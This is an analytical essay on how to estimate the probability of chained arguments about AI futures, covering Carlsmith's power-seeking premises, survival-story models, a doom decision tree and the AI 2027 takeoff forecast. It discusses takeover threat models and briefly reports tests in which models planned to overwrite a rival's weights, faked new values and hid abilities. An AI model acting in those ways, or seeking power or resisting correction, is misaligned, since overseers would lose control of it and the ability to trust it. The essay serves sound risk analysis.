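# Chained causal arguments in optimistic and pessimistic AI narratives

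## What a chained argument is and how its probability is worked out

A chained argument reaches its conclusion through a series of steps, each of which is supposed to make the next one happen or become likely. Many claims about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have this form, whether they end in general prosperity, runaway self-improvement by machines, or the loss of human control. People who accept one of these endings often dismiss another as far-fetched. It therefore matters how to estimate a chain's probability, and whether a method that lowers the estimate for one ending would also lower it for the others.

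### Three chains with one form

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gives a hopeful chain in *The Gentle Singularity*. AI speeds up science and raises productivity, the world gets richer so quickly that new policies become thinkable, people whose jobs disappear find other things to do, and everyone ends up with "better stuff". The conditions he attaches are also steps in the chain. He writes that abundant intelligence and energy can in theory bring anything else, given "good governance". He also says people must solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act reliably on what people collectively want over the long term) and then spread access to the technology widely.

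*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out an economic model of such a chain, in which AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and pushes workers to look for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. Every step in the chain can therefore happen and the overall effect can still be small.

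The second chain ends in an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which enlarges the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems. The paper also lists four frictions that could break the loop: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. The models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) do not support the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck in the loop may prevent it.

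The philosopher David Thorstad states the pessimistic chain compactly in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), although he doubts the argument. The chain has six premises: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems turn out to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) the problem grows until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Thorstad takes these premises from a 2025 work by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), set out a slightly fuller version and is the best-known attempt to put numbers on such a chain.

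In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) depict catastrophe as a series of steps, from hazardous AI activity through failed intervention to failed recovery. They insist that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not automatically support the others. The same rule applies to the other two chains. Proof that AI systems write good code supports the first step of the intelligence explosion, but does not show whether returns will diminish. A measured rise in productivity also does not show who will receive the gains.

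### Multiplying the steps

A step is an event or condition that either comes about or does not. Its conditional probability is its probability given that all the earlier steps have happened, written P(B | A) for step B after step A. The chain rule then gives the probability that every step happens:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

and so on for as many steps as there are. Carlsmith attaches the condition to each premise after the first. Thorstad drops it when he restates them, which does no harm to his purpose, since he wants to attack particular premises. Anyone who wants to multiply has to put it back.

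A prosperity chain might have five steps: AI can do most office work, firms adopt it, output rises steeply, most households share in the gains, and the people AI displaces live well. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the first two together have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The probability falls to 51% with three steps, 41% with four and 33% with all five. For a chain of ten such steps, it would be 11%.

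| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |

For a ten-step chain to have a 50% chance of being right, each step needs a probability of about 93%, which is high for any claim about the 2030s. The calculation in the table is the same whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, so someone who thinks it refutes the case for doom has to apply it to the case for prosperity as well.

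The chain rule doesn't require the steps to be independent, but people implicitly assume independence when they multiply the probabilities they would give each step on its own. Suppose AI progress will turn out either fast or slow, with even odds, and that each of two steps has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step on its own has a probability of 50%, and multiplying those figures gives 25%. But if the first step happens, progress is probably fast, and the second step's probability rises to 82%. The probability that both steps happen is therefore 50% × 82% = 41%. The steps are correlated because both depend on the speed of progress, and an estimator who overlooks that shared cause will miss the correlation.

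Steps can also be negatively correlated, so that an early step towards disaster makes a later one less likely. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that a serious but containable AI failure would set off product recalls, new laws and international agreements. In that case, multiplying the stand-alone probabilities would overstate the danger.

### All of the steps, or any one of them

Engineers who write formal safety arguments distinguish two ways in which premises can support a conclusion. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines a conjunctive argument as one in which every premise must be true for the conclusion to stand. In a disjunctive argument, any one premise is enough. A chain is conjunctive, so its probability can never exceed that of its least likely step. When an argument is disjunctive,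 the outcome is at least as likely as the most likely route to it.

The probability of a disjunction is one minus the product of the chances that each route fails. If each of five hazards has a 20% chance of striking, given that the earlier ones have not, there is a 33% chance of escaping all five and a 67% chance of meeting at least one. The prosperity chain has the same numbers, because five steps that each have an 80% chance of going right are also five ways to go wrong at 20% each.

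Calling doom "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" therefore settles little about its probability, which has to come from the facts. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith, who treats catastrophe as needing six conditions together, with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thinks any of several conditions could cause it. Soares's model becomes a conjunction when restated in terms of survival, because survival requires several things to all go well. A reply to the forum question *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* makes the general point that any such claim can logically be rewritten in either form.

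Overlooking a shared cause makes a chain look too unlikely and a list of alternative routes look too likely. In the example of fast and slow progress, the chance of at least one of the two steps is 59%, but treating them as independent gives 75%. Herd and colleagues concede that the standard formulas for combining evidence assume independence and that real cases often violate this assumption, for instance when several measurements rely on the same dataset.

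Most real risks are partly conjunctive and partly disjunctive. According to *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, the danger from any single project to build advanced AI is conjunctive, while the danger across a series of projects is disjunctive. If each of ten projects had a 5% chance of disaster and the projects were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%. If all ten used the same training methods and had the same blind spots, that chance could stay close to 5%.

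### One route and the outcome

Multiplying a chain gives the probability of one route. The outcome may arrive by another, so its full probability is

P(outcome) = P(chain) + P(chain breaks) × P(outcome | chain breaks)

where the last step of the chain is the outcome itself. If the five-step prosperity chain has a probability of 33%, and prosperity would still have a 10% chance should the chain break somewhere, the total comes to just under 40%. For an unlikely chain the second term can outweigh the first. A chain at 5%, with the same 10% chance by other routes, gives 14.5%, and about two thirds of that lies outside the story.

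Carlsmith's six premises multiply to roughly 5% for catastrophe by 2070, but he calls estimates of this kind lower bounds because catastrophe could also happen in other ways. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise, or systems that fall short of his definition of advanced AI might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. (By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, for reasons that go beyond this adjustment.) Other chained arguments need the same allowance. Chan and colleagues concentrate on an explosion driven by software advances alone, but better hardware could contribute too. Prosperity could also come without AI taking over most office work, so it would be a mistake to report 33% as the chance of prosperity, just as it would be to report 5% as the chance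 of doom.

The bound depends on the accuracy of the estimates used to calculate it. If someone has overestimated several steps, the product may well be higher than the true probability of the outcome, in which case it is not a lower bound.

### Scoring before and after

"Scoring" a chain can mean giving it a probability beforehand, as in the arithmetic so far, or grading that probability once events are known. For grading, forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who gave 80% to a step that then happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

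Brier's original formula counts both the event and its absence, so it runs from 0 to 2, double the scale now in common use. He wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say anything other than what they believed. He wrote that someone who puts down only certainties without the skill to justify them is fooling nobody but himself. He also tested calibration by comparing stated probabilities with how often rain fell. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% probability, about 80% of them happen. In 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that the stated probabilities and observed frequencies were related but did not match closely enough, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

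Rain is frequent enough to provide the data for such a table. Human extinction could happen only once, and no one would be left to check the forecast. Even for less extreme endings, a single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast's accuracy, because an event given a 33% probability should still happen a third of the time. The intermediate steps are easier to check, but all three chains begin in much the same way, with capable AI that people use widely. When those early steps come true, all three endings become more likely, which doesn't show which story is right.

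### Two opposite worries

Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, yet people in experiments often rate the more detailed story as more probable, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith was somewhat uneasy about his own argument because it struck him as "a very specific way things could go".

The other worry is that splitting a claim into steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The online entry *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that people lean towards middling probabilities, so anyone who adds enough stages can push the product towards zero. The number of stages is largely up to the author. Chan and colleagues describe the intelligence explosion in two parts, but it has six if overcoming each of their four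 frictions counts as a further step. At 80% a step, the two-step version comes to 64% and the six-step version to 26%, although the facts about AI are the same. To keep the six-step version at 64%, an estimator would have to raise each figure to about 93%, which many people are reluctant to do. But Carlsmith warns that squeezing an argument into very few premises can hide how much has to go right for it to hold.

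The two worries call for opposite corrections to a chain's probability, which makes a double standard possible. A partisan can give the other side's chain a lower probability on the grounds that it is just a story, then cite the multiple-stage fallacy when someone raises the same objection to a chain they favour.

Several kinds of evidence can help show which correction a given chain needs. Written arguments show which steps an author thinks are necessary and which go unstated, though a clear list of premises is not evidence that they are true. Probability theory can be used to work out what follows from a set of numbers, but not to supply them. Experiments can show people misjudging combinations of events for which the experimenter knows the right answer, but most involve questions far simpler than the future of AI. Panels of forecasters show how informed people's answers change when they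 judge a question as a whole or in steps, and how much they disagree. Base rates, the frequencies of an outcome in similar past cases, avoid the need to estimate each step, but people can disagree about which cases are similar enough. Outcomes are the strictest test, but so far they exist only for the early links.

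## Arguments for doom written out as premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021, when he worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report gives a probability and a reason for each of its six premises. Other writers have since structured arguments about the same outcome differently, as a list of ways to survive, a tree with two branches that lead to disaster, or a slow decay with no decisive moment. Someone who answers "50%" to every question can end up with a probability of doom anywhere from 2% to 94%, depending on which questions the writer asks.

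### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning that their models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power.

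Carlsmith expects such systems to have a reason to seek power by default, because power helps with almost any objective. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. He notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist cleanup, whereas a capable AI system with a harmful objective might well resist efforts to contain it. He puts less weight than some other writers on runaway self-improvement or on one actor coming to dominate the world.

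| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
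| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure comes from his own forecast of AI progress. The 20% chance he gives the second premise of being false covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems, none of them an APS system, will do most of the work. On the third premise, full control over a system's objectives looks very difficult to him, but developers may not need it as long as the system doesn't seek power in the situations it actually encounters. He finds it much harder to judge how difficult building such a system is compared with building a misaligned one that still looks attractive, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many of the bad ones before anyone deploys them. The fourth premise is more likely if the second and third are true, since companies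 would then probably have systems that are both tempting and faulty. However, he expects smaller accidents to give warning first. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control. He writes of the sixth, "I haven't thought about this one very much".

The two premises at 40% do most to hold the total down. Raising both to 80% would quadruple it, to about 21%. When Carlsmith put his low-end and high-end figures into the calculation, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%. That is a wide range, but it does not take extreme inputs to produce it: six premises that average about 46% give 1%, and six that average about 86% give 40%. His central estimate also drifted between 1% and 10% with his mood and with whatever considerations were on his mind. His note of May 2022, which raised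 the total to more than 10%, gives no new figures for the separate premises. (A panel of superforecasters later put its own numbers on the premises and reached a lower total.)

He cautions that the people he talks to most about these questions are his friends and colleagues, most of whom are in that circle because they worry about AI. He tried "hazily" to allow for this in his numbers, so the 5% already includes a discount, though readers can't tell how large it is.

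### The same argument, shorter and upside down

Because the number of premises might affect the answer, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in an appendix. The short version has three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive (35%), and the deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). Multiplying these gives 4.6%. He then negated each premise, so that any one of the negations would be enough to avoid this catastrophe. Their probabilities are 35%, 65% and 80%, and the chance of avoiding it is 1 − (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20), or about 95%. A six-premise version of the argument for avoiding catastrophe also gives about 95%.

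The agreement is weak evidence that 5% is right, because Carlsmith set out to make the versions consistent. He had also grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias. In the short version, he reasonably adjusted his estimate for the second premise to fit his earlier numbers, rather than estimating it independently. He lowered it from 40% to 35% because the short version no longer assumes strong incentives. Since 35% equals 80% × 40% plus 20% × 15%, he must have thought the premise had about a 15% chance of holding without those incentives.

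The estimates are also slightly inconsistent. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the three-premise version should be at least as probable as the six-premise one, but its estimate is slightly lower. Both round to 5%, and Carlsmith says that differences of this size are noise. A better test would give each version to people who had not seen the others.

Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, divides the argument differently, using four premises and a deadline of 2100: (1) it is possible to build AI that could disempower humanity; (2) because of competition and poor coordination, somebody will build it; (3) because alignment is hard and many groups are building, some of that AI will be misaligned; and (4) disempowering humanity would serve a wide range of misaligned goals. Dung's first premise already includes the ability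 to overpower everyone, whereas Carlsmith leaves that question until the fifth premise, after a trillion dollars of damage has given people a reason to react. Matching the two lists premise by premise would therefore pair different claims that have similar labels.

### When survival is the chain

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares (2021) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the premises in Carlsmith's short version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought this too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because some catastrophes would not fit the premises. In his view, most of the remaining chance of avoiding catastrophe came from the possibility that advanced AI would arrive later than he expected.

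His total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. They disagree most about the final premise, that misaligned systems would bring humanity down, which accounts for a factor of nearly 5. The difficulty of alignment accounts for a factor of 2.7, and timing for a factor of 1.3.

Soares thinks that a single system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else, through the quality of its thinking alone. One of his examples is a swarm of tiny machines that spreads unnoticed through every human bloodstream and then kills everyone at once. He also expects such abilities to arrive in jumps, since a design for these machines that is 90% right does not do 90% of the job. Carlsmith questions both points. He replies that early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet and took years to improve, and that other technologies might develop in the same way. He also says that it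 is harder to tell a story of a takeover without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Soares answers that these, together with direct manipulation of human minds and undiscovered physics, are easily enough. Much of the argument is therefore about engineering and how well the rest of the world could defend itself, and probability theory adds little to it.

Yudkowsky, like Soares, sees survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an answer written for newcomers, he thinks humanity's response falls short in so many ways that fixing any one of them would do little good. If survival needs four things and each has a 10% chance, the chance of getting all four is 0.01%. Raising one to 90% lifts the combined chance only to 0.09%, while raising all four to 90% lifts it to 66%.

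This arithmetic is right only if all four things are necessary. If good technical work on alignment could save humanity even with poor regulation and reckless companies, it is an alternative to those other things, and the calculation has to be done differently.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity could survive, and argues that doom requires all four to fail. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for AI to become powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems arrive, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. The paper compares the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from accident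 prevention in which disaster happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

To find the probability of doom, they multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They do this for several imaginary people:

| Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" | Pessimist |
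|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau (ban) | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Doom** | 0.01% | 6% | 22% | 48% | 66% |

The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. The paper also reports a 24% to 81% probability of doom for someone who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance, but the lower figure should be 32%.

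Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the strong optimist is too confident and that doom has a probability of at least 5% or so. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the probability of doom at or below 5%, alignment and oversight would need a combined chance of at least 75% of saving humanity if both plateaus failed, and Cappelen and colleagues see serious obstacles to both. They also see obstacles to the plateaus. AI is attracting a great deal of money and talent, and even millions of human-level systems might be dangerous if they ran the economy and the weapons. A ban would have to hold worldwide, although every country would gain by breaking it. Oversight depends on fallible people and on switches that can fail, and small risks add up over time. With a 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting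 a thousand years.

The thousand-year period comes from the authors' definition of survival, which covers "a few thousand years". Much of their pessimism about oversight and bans depends on that definition, although they think their challenges also apply to shorter periods. They count near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful choice as failures to survive. They do not count a world in which AI governs but leaves people free in their personal lives, though many other writers would call that doom.

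Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects to the survival stories paper's treatment of the alignment story. The paper argues that AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's. Svarc replies that nation states have such goals too, and no one would conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. That conclusion would also require a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the temperament of the people who control them. Svarc sees a similar gap in the appeal to instrumental convergence. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but it does not follow that more power is always in his interest. To conclude that AI systems will destroy humanity, the paper would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, an AI system's best plan is to pursue power even if humanity is destroyed in the process. Svarc finds no defence of that claim. The empirical evidence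 also seems weak to Svarc. The paper cites a list of AI failures to show the limits of training models on human feedback, but half of the examples are older than the technique.

In their reply, also from 2025, Cappelen and colleagues concede a good part of this. They say they were trying only to lower the estimated probability of alignment, not to prove that it will fail. Deterrence helps keep the peace between states of comparable strength, but they doubt it would restrain AI systems vastly stronger than people. They would be content if instrumental convergence took a few percentage points off the chance of alignment. An optimist who starts at 90% would still be confident after losing a few points, so the case against that optimism has to rest mostly on Cappelen and colleagues' other considerations.

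One of these is newer evidence from tests of leading models. Researchers had found one model that planned to replace a competitor's weights (the numbers that make up a model) with its own, and others that pretended to have new values or hid their abilities. These findings bear directly on whether AI systems will seek power against their developers' wishes. They bear much less on whether such behaviour could end in extinction, which was Svarc's first complaint.

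In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, another response to the paper, Dung describes a survival story that fits badly into the list. Many superhuman systems, some of them misaligned, might exist without human oversight and stop each other from taking over. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" would not help much, because people cannot estimate the chance of scenarios they have not thought of. Dung concludes that a list of survival stories tends to overestimate the probability of doom, while a list of premises tends to underestimate it because it can miss routes to disaster. Using both should give a range. If the supposed minimum came out above the supposed maximum, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

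Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that there may be other ways humanity could survive, but doubt that they have missed much. Someone listing the reasons a friend might not come to a party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, will seldom overlook the real one. But people have a lot of experience with parties and none with surviving superintelligence. Soares, who is far more pessimistic than Cappelen and colleagues, told Carlsmith that most of his hope lay in some surprise he had not yet thought of.

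Dung's range also needs two estimates of the same thing, but Carlsmith's 5% is the risk by 2070, while the moderate optimist's 6% covers thousands of years. The layers may also share weaknesses. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that if we have no idea how well each layer works, the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears.

### A tree with two branches to doom

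Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, draw a decision tree in which doom can arrive early or late. It has four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Given that, p₂ is the chance that AI takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ is the chance that its goals are then misaligned. If they start out aligned, p₄ is the chance that the AI is not corrigible, so that no one can correct its goals when they later prove to be flawed. Then

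P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The first term covers the familiar story of misaligned AI. The second covers cases such as an AI-run economy that emits a pollutant whose dangers become clear only later, when the AI resists any change of course.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route has a probability of 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of nearly 19%. The other 81% consists of no transformative AI (50%), transformative AI without a takeover (25%), and an outcome called cornucopia (6.25%), in which AI runs an explosion of growth and stays on humanity's side.

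The "radically agnostic" case treats each of the four questions in the tree as a coin toss, yet it makes doom three times as likely as cornucopia, because after a takeover either kind of failure leads to doom, while cornucopia requires avoiding both. The tree is also built on the assumption that human decision-making would slow the economy too much for explosive growth, so its best ending requires an AI takeover. Anyone who thinks people could stay in charge and still have abundance would need to redraw the tree before putting in any numbers.

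In another of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, transformative AI is certain, a takeover has an 80% chance, and misalignment and incorrigibility have a 10% chance each. The probability of doom is then 15%, close to the agnostic's 19%, but the probability of cornucopia is now 65%. Two people can therefore have a similar P(doom) and still disagree widely about the other outcomes. Growiec and Prettner made up the inputs so that the results would match well-known people's public estimates of doom, and they warn readers not to attribute those inputs to those people.

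### Damage that builds up

Some routes to disaster have no decisive step. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which strike all at once, from accumulative risks, which build up over time. A financial crisis, unlike a nuclear war, is accumulative, because the system loses resilience for years without anyone noticing or correcting it. AI might weaken economies and political institutions in the same way, through many harms that each look tolerable.

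A list of premises suits this badly. The harms could come in almost any order, and each could make the next one worse. A rate of risk that changes over time is a better fit, and Growiec and Prettner's model includes one. If m(t) is the rate at time t, the chance of surviving until time T is

M(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt)

Suppose the annual risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by a tenth of a percentage point a year. Over the first 30 years it never exceeds 3%, and no single year stands out as the one when things went wrong, but the chance of disaster over the whole period is 1 − e^(−0.45), or 36%.

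Kate Vredenburgh, another critic of the survival stories paper, argues that this makes such risks hard to guard against, since no one year of AI development would justify a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year also makes AI harder to remove from society later, and that a careful decision-maker would take this into account. They add that their four stories can include slow disasters because the stories cover such a long period. Slow disasters do fit that classification, but someone asked for the chance that oversight fails will probably picture an AI system escaping control, and so leave slow decline out of the estimate.

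### The missing last steps

Most of these arguments give little detail about their last steps. Carlsmith concentrates on his second to fifth premises and gives the sixth only a few words. Cappelen and colleagues set aside the question of how AI would destroy humanity. Growiec and Prettner's tree has no step between a misaligned takeover and doom. They argue that a system pursuing almost any goal would seek more and more energy, that the supply is finite, and that the AI would decide who gets it. If a misaligned or incorrigible AI in control led to doom only half the time, the probability of doom in their agnostic case would fall from 19% to 9%.

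Sienicki and Sienicki say that an argument for an existential catastrophe must explain how people's remaining options for survival or recovery become permanently unavailable. A story of great harm does not explain this, however convincing it is.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an outcome can be predictable even when the route to it is not. A beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands to know exactly how an AI would attack, since any one route is less likely than the outcome.

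But we can be confident about the chess game because the rules are fixed and champions have a long record of beating beginners, and there is no such record for AI takeovers. The comparison also assumes that the AI is playing to win. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical response to the book, rejects the claim that catastrophe is more than 98% likely. It takes the book's core argument to begin from our inability to predict what AI systems will do once they are much more powerful than they were in training. On that reading, the goals of future AI are in dispute as well as its methods, and the chess comparison provides no evidence about goals.

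Optimists can use the same defence. Someone who expects displaced workers to find new occupations cannot name them all, and may reply that people always found new work in the past even though no one foresaw what it would be. A reader who accepts from one side that an outcome can be predicted without knowing how it will come about needs a reason to reject that claim from the other. There may be a good reason, such as a longer record of similar cases, but it has to come from outside the argument.

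### What the layout contributes

Answering "50%" to every question shows how much of a result comes from the structure alone.

| Structure | Doom if every answer is 50% |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | 1.6% |
| Four survival stories, any one of which is enough | 6.3% |
| Carlsmith's three premises | 12.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner's tree | 18.8% |
| Survival that needs four things to go right | 93.8% |

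A careful person would give different answers to these questions because they concern different things. A 50% chance that AI developers will face strong incentives is not comparable to a 50% chance that a worldwide ban will hold. But someone who is unsure about everything and answers each question with a probability near 50% will get a final number that mostly reflects how the author structured the argument.

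Even reviewers who all applied Carlsmith's framework reached results that differed by about six orders of magnitude. Writing out the premises makes it possible to find the source of such a gap. Soares's total is 77% and Carlsmith's is 5%. Comparing their premises shows that timing explains little of the difference, and that they disagree mostly over whether the world could contain a misaligned system. One gives 95% on that question and the other 20%. Both figures are personal judgements, and multiplying them by the probabilities of the other premises cannot show which is more accurate.

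## Takeoff scenarios and the ten-step case against early AGI

Most arguments for doom cover the arrival of powerful AI in a single premise. Carlsmith, for example, gives it a 65% chance by 2070. Other writers have expanded that premise into a chain of steps. One group wrote a story with specific dates, in which AI progress accelerates until it produces superintelligence at the end of 2027. Two other writers listed ten conditions and concluded that AI has a 0.4% chance of being able to do nearly all human work by 2043. Both arguments about the speed of AI progress require several claims to be true together, though this is obvious only in the list.

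### Writing *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises (wargames about how events might unfold), comments from more than 100 people, and Daniel Kokotajlo's experience as a researcher at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text in a livelier style, which matters because vivid detail can make a story more convincing without making it more likely.

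The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, its AI agents and those of its rivals are clumsy. By the end of that year it is building the world's biggest data centres, and by March 2027 it has automated coding. The writers say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and the first they finished was the "race" ending, in which AI takes over. They then wrote the "slowdown" ending, which took several attempts, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The two endings deserve different weight as forecasts, because the writers reached the race ending by working forwards but chose the kind of outcome they wanted for the slowdown ending before working out how to get there.

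### From automated coding to superintelligence

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In *AI 2027* most of it takes nine months. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why they think it could be so quick. For each of four milestones along the way, they estimate how much AI at that level speeds up the improvement of AI software, and how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI's help and with a fixed supply of computing power.

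| Milestone | Date in the story | Research speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the coding in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best researcher's whole job on the same terms | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
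| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

Each step shortens the next because the AI that it produces joins the research. The speed-up also grows during a step. If it rises exponentially with progress, from *a* at the start to *b* at the end, a step that would take people *H* years takes

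H × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

calendar years. For the step from coder to researcher this gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5, or 0.4 years. The chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher brings the median down to about 0.3. The 19-year step also shrinks to 0.3 years, and the 95-year step to 0.16 years, or two months. In all, 118 years of human research fit into about nine months. If the speed-up had stayed at 5, they would have taken almost 24 years, so nearly all of the story's pace comes from the feedback.

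The three medians add up to nine months, which matches the story's dates. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the whole passage is 13 months, which puts superintelligence in April 2028. The story is faster than their overall median because it gives every step its median time, whereas a step expected to take four months can overrun by decades but can finish at most four months early. Their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, even assuming the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch expected the first step to take about seven months and the second about a year, compared with four months each in the supplement.

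The human-only times depend heavily on a few guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland get 19 years by supposing that it takes ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and another five to match the company's best. The second step increases total effort by half, from 10 years to 15. They define the superintelligent researcher as twice as big a jump, so effort has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which is 19 more years. If they had supposed ten years instead of five for the second step, the same calculation would have given 60 years.

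They also have to assume how quickly returns diminish. In their model, each doubling of total research effort doubles the AI's research ability *r* times, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Their median case implies an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model they adapted, estimated it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch argue that it is probably near or below 1, because research also needs data and computing power for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the usual measurements track how much less computing power new methods need to match old results, and so miss the value of abilities that older methods could never have reached. They may be right, but they concede that such gains are harder to measure.

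### Speed-ups that multiply too well

Kokotajlo and Lifland get the speed-up of 5 by multiplying several factors. Coding would go about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. They therefore estimate how much fast coding would help the rest of the work: concentrating computing power on the best project (a factor of 1.5 to 3), running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), wasting less (1.2 to 2) and designing richer experiments (1.1 to 1.5), with a small deduction because copies of one AI share its blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they round down to 5.

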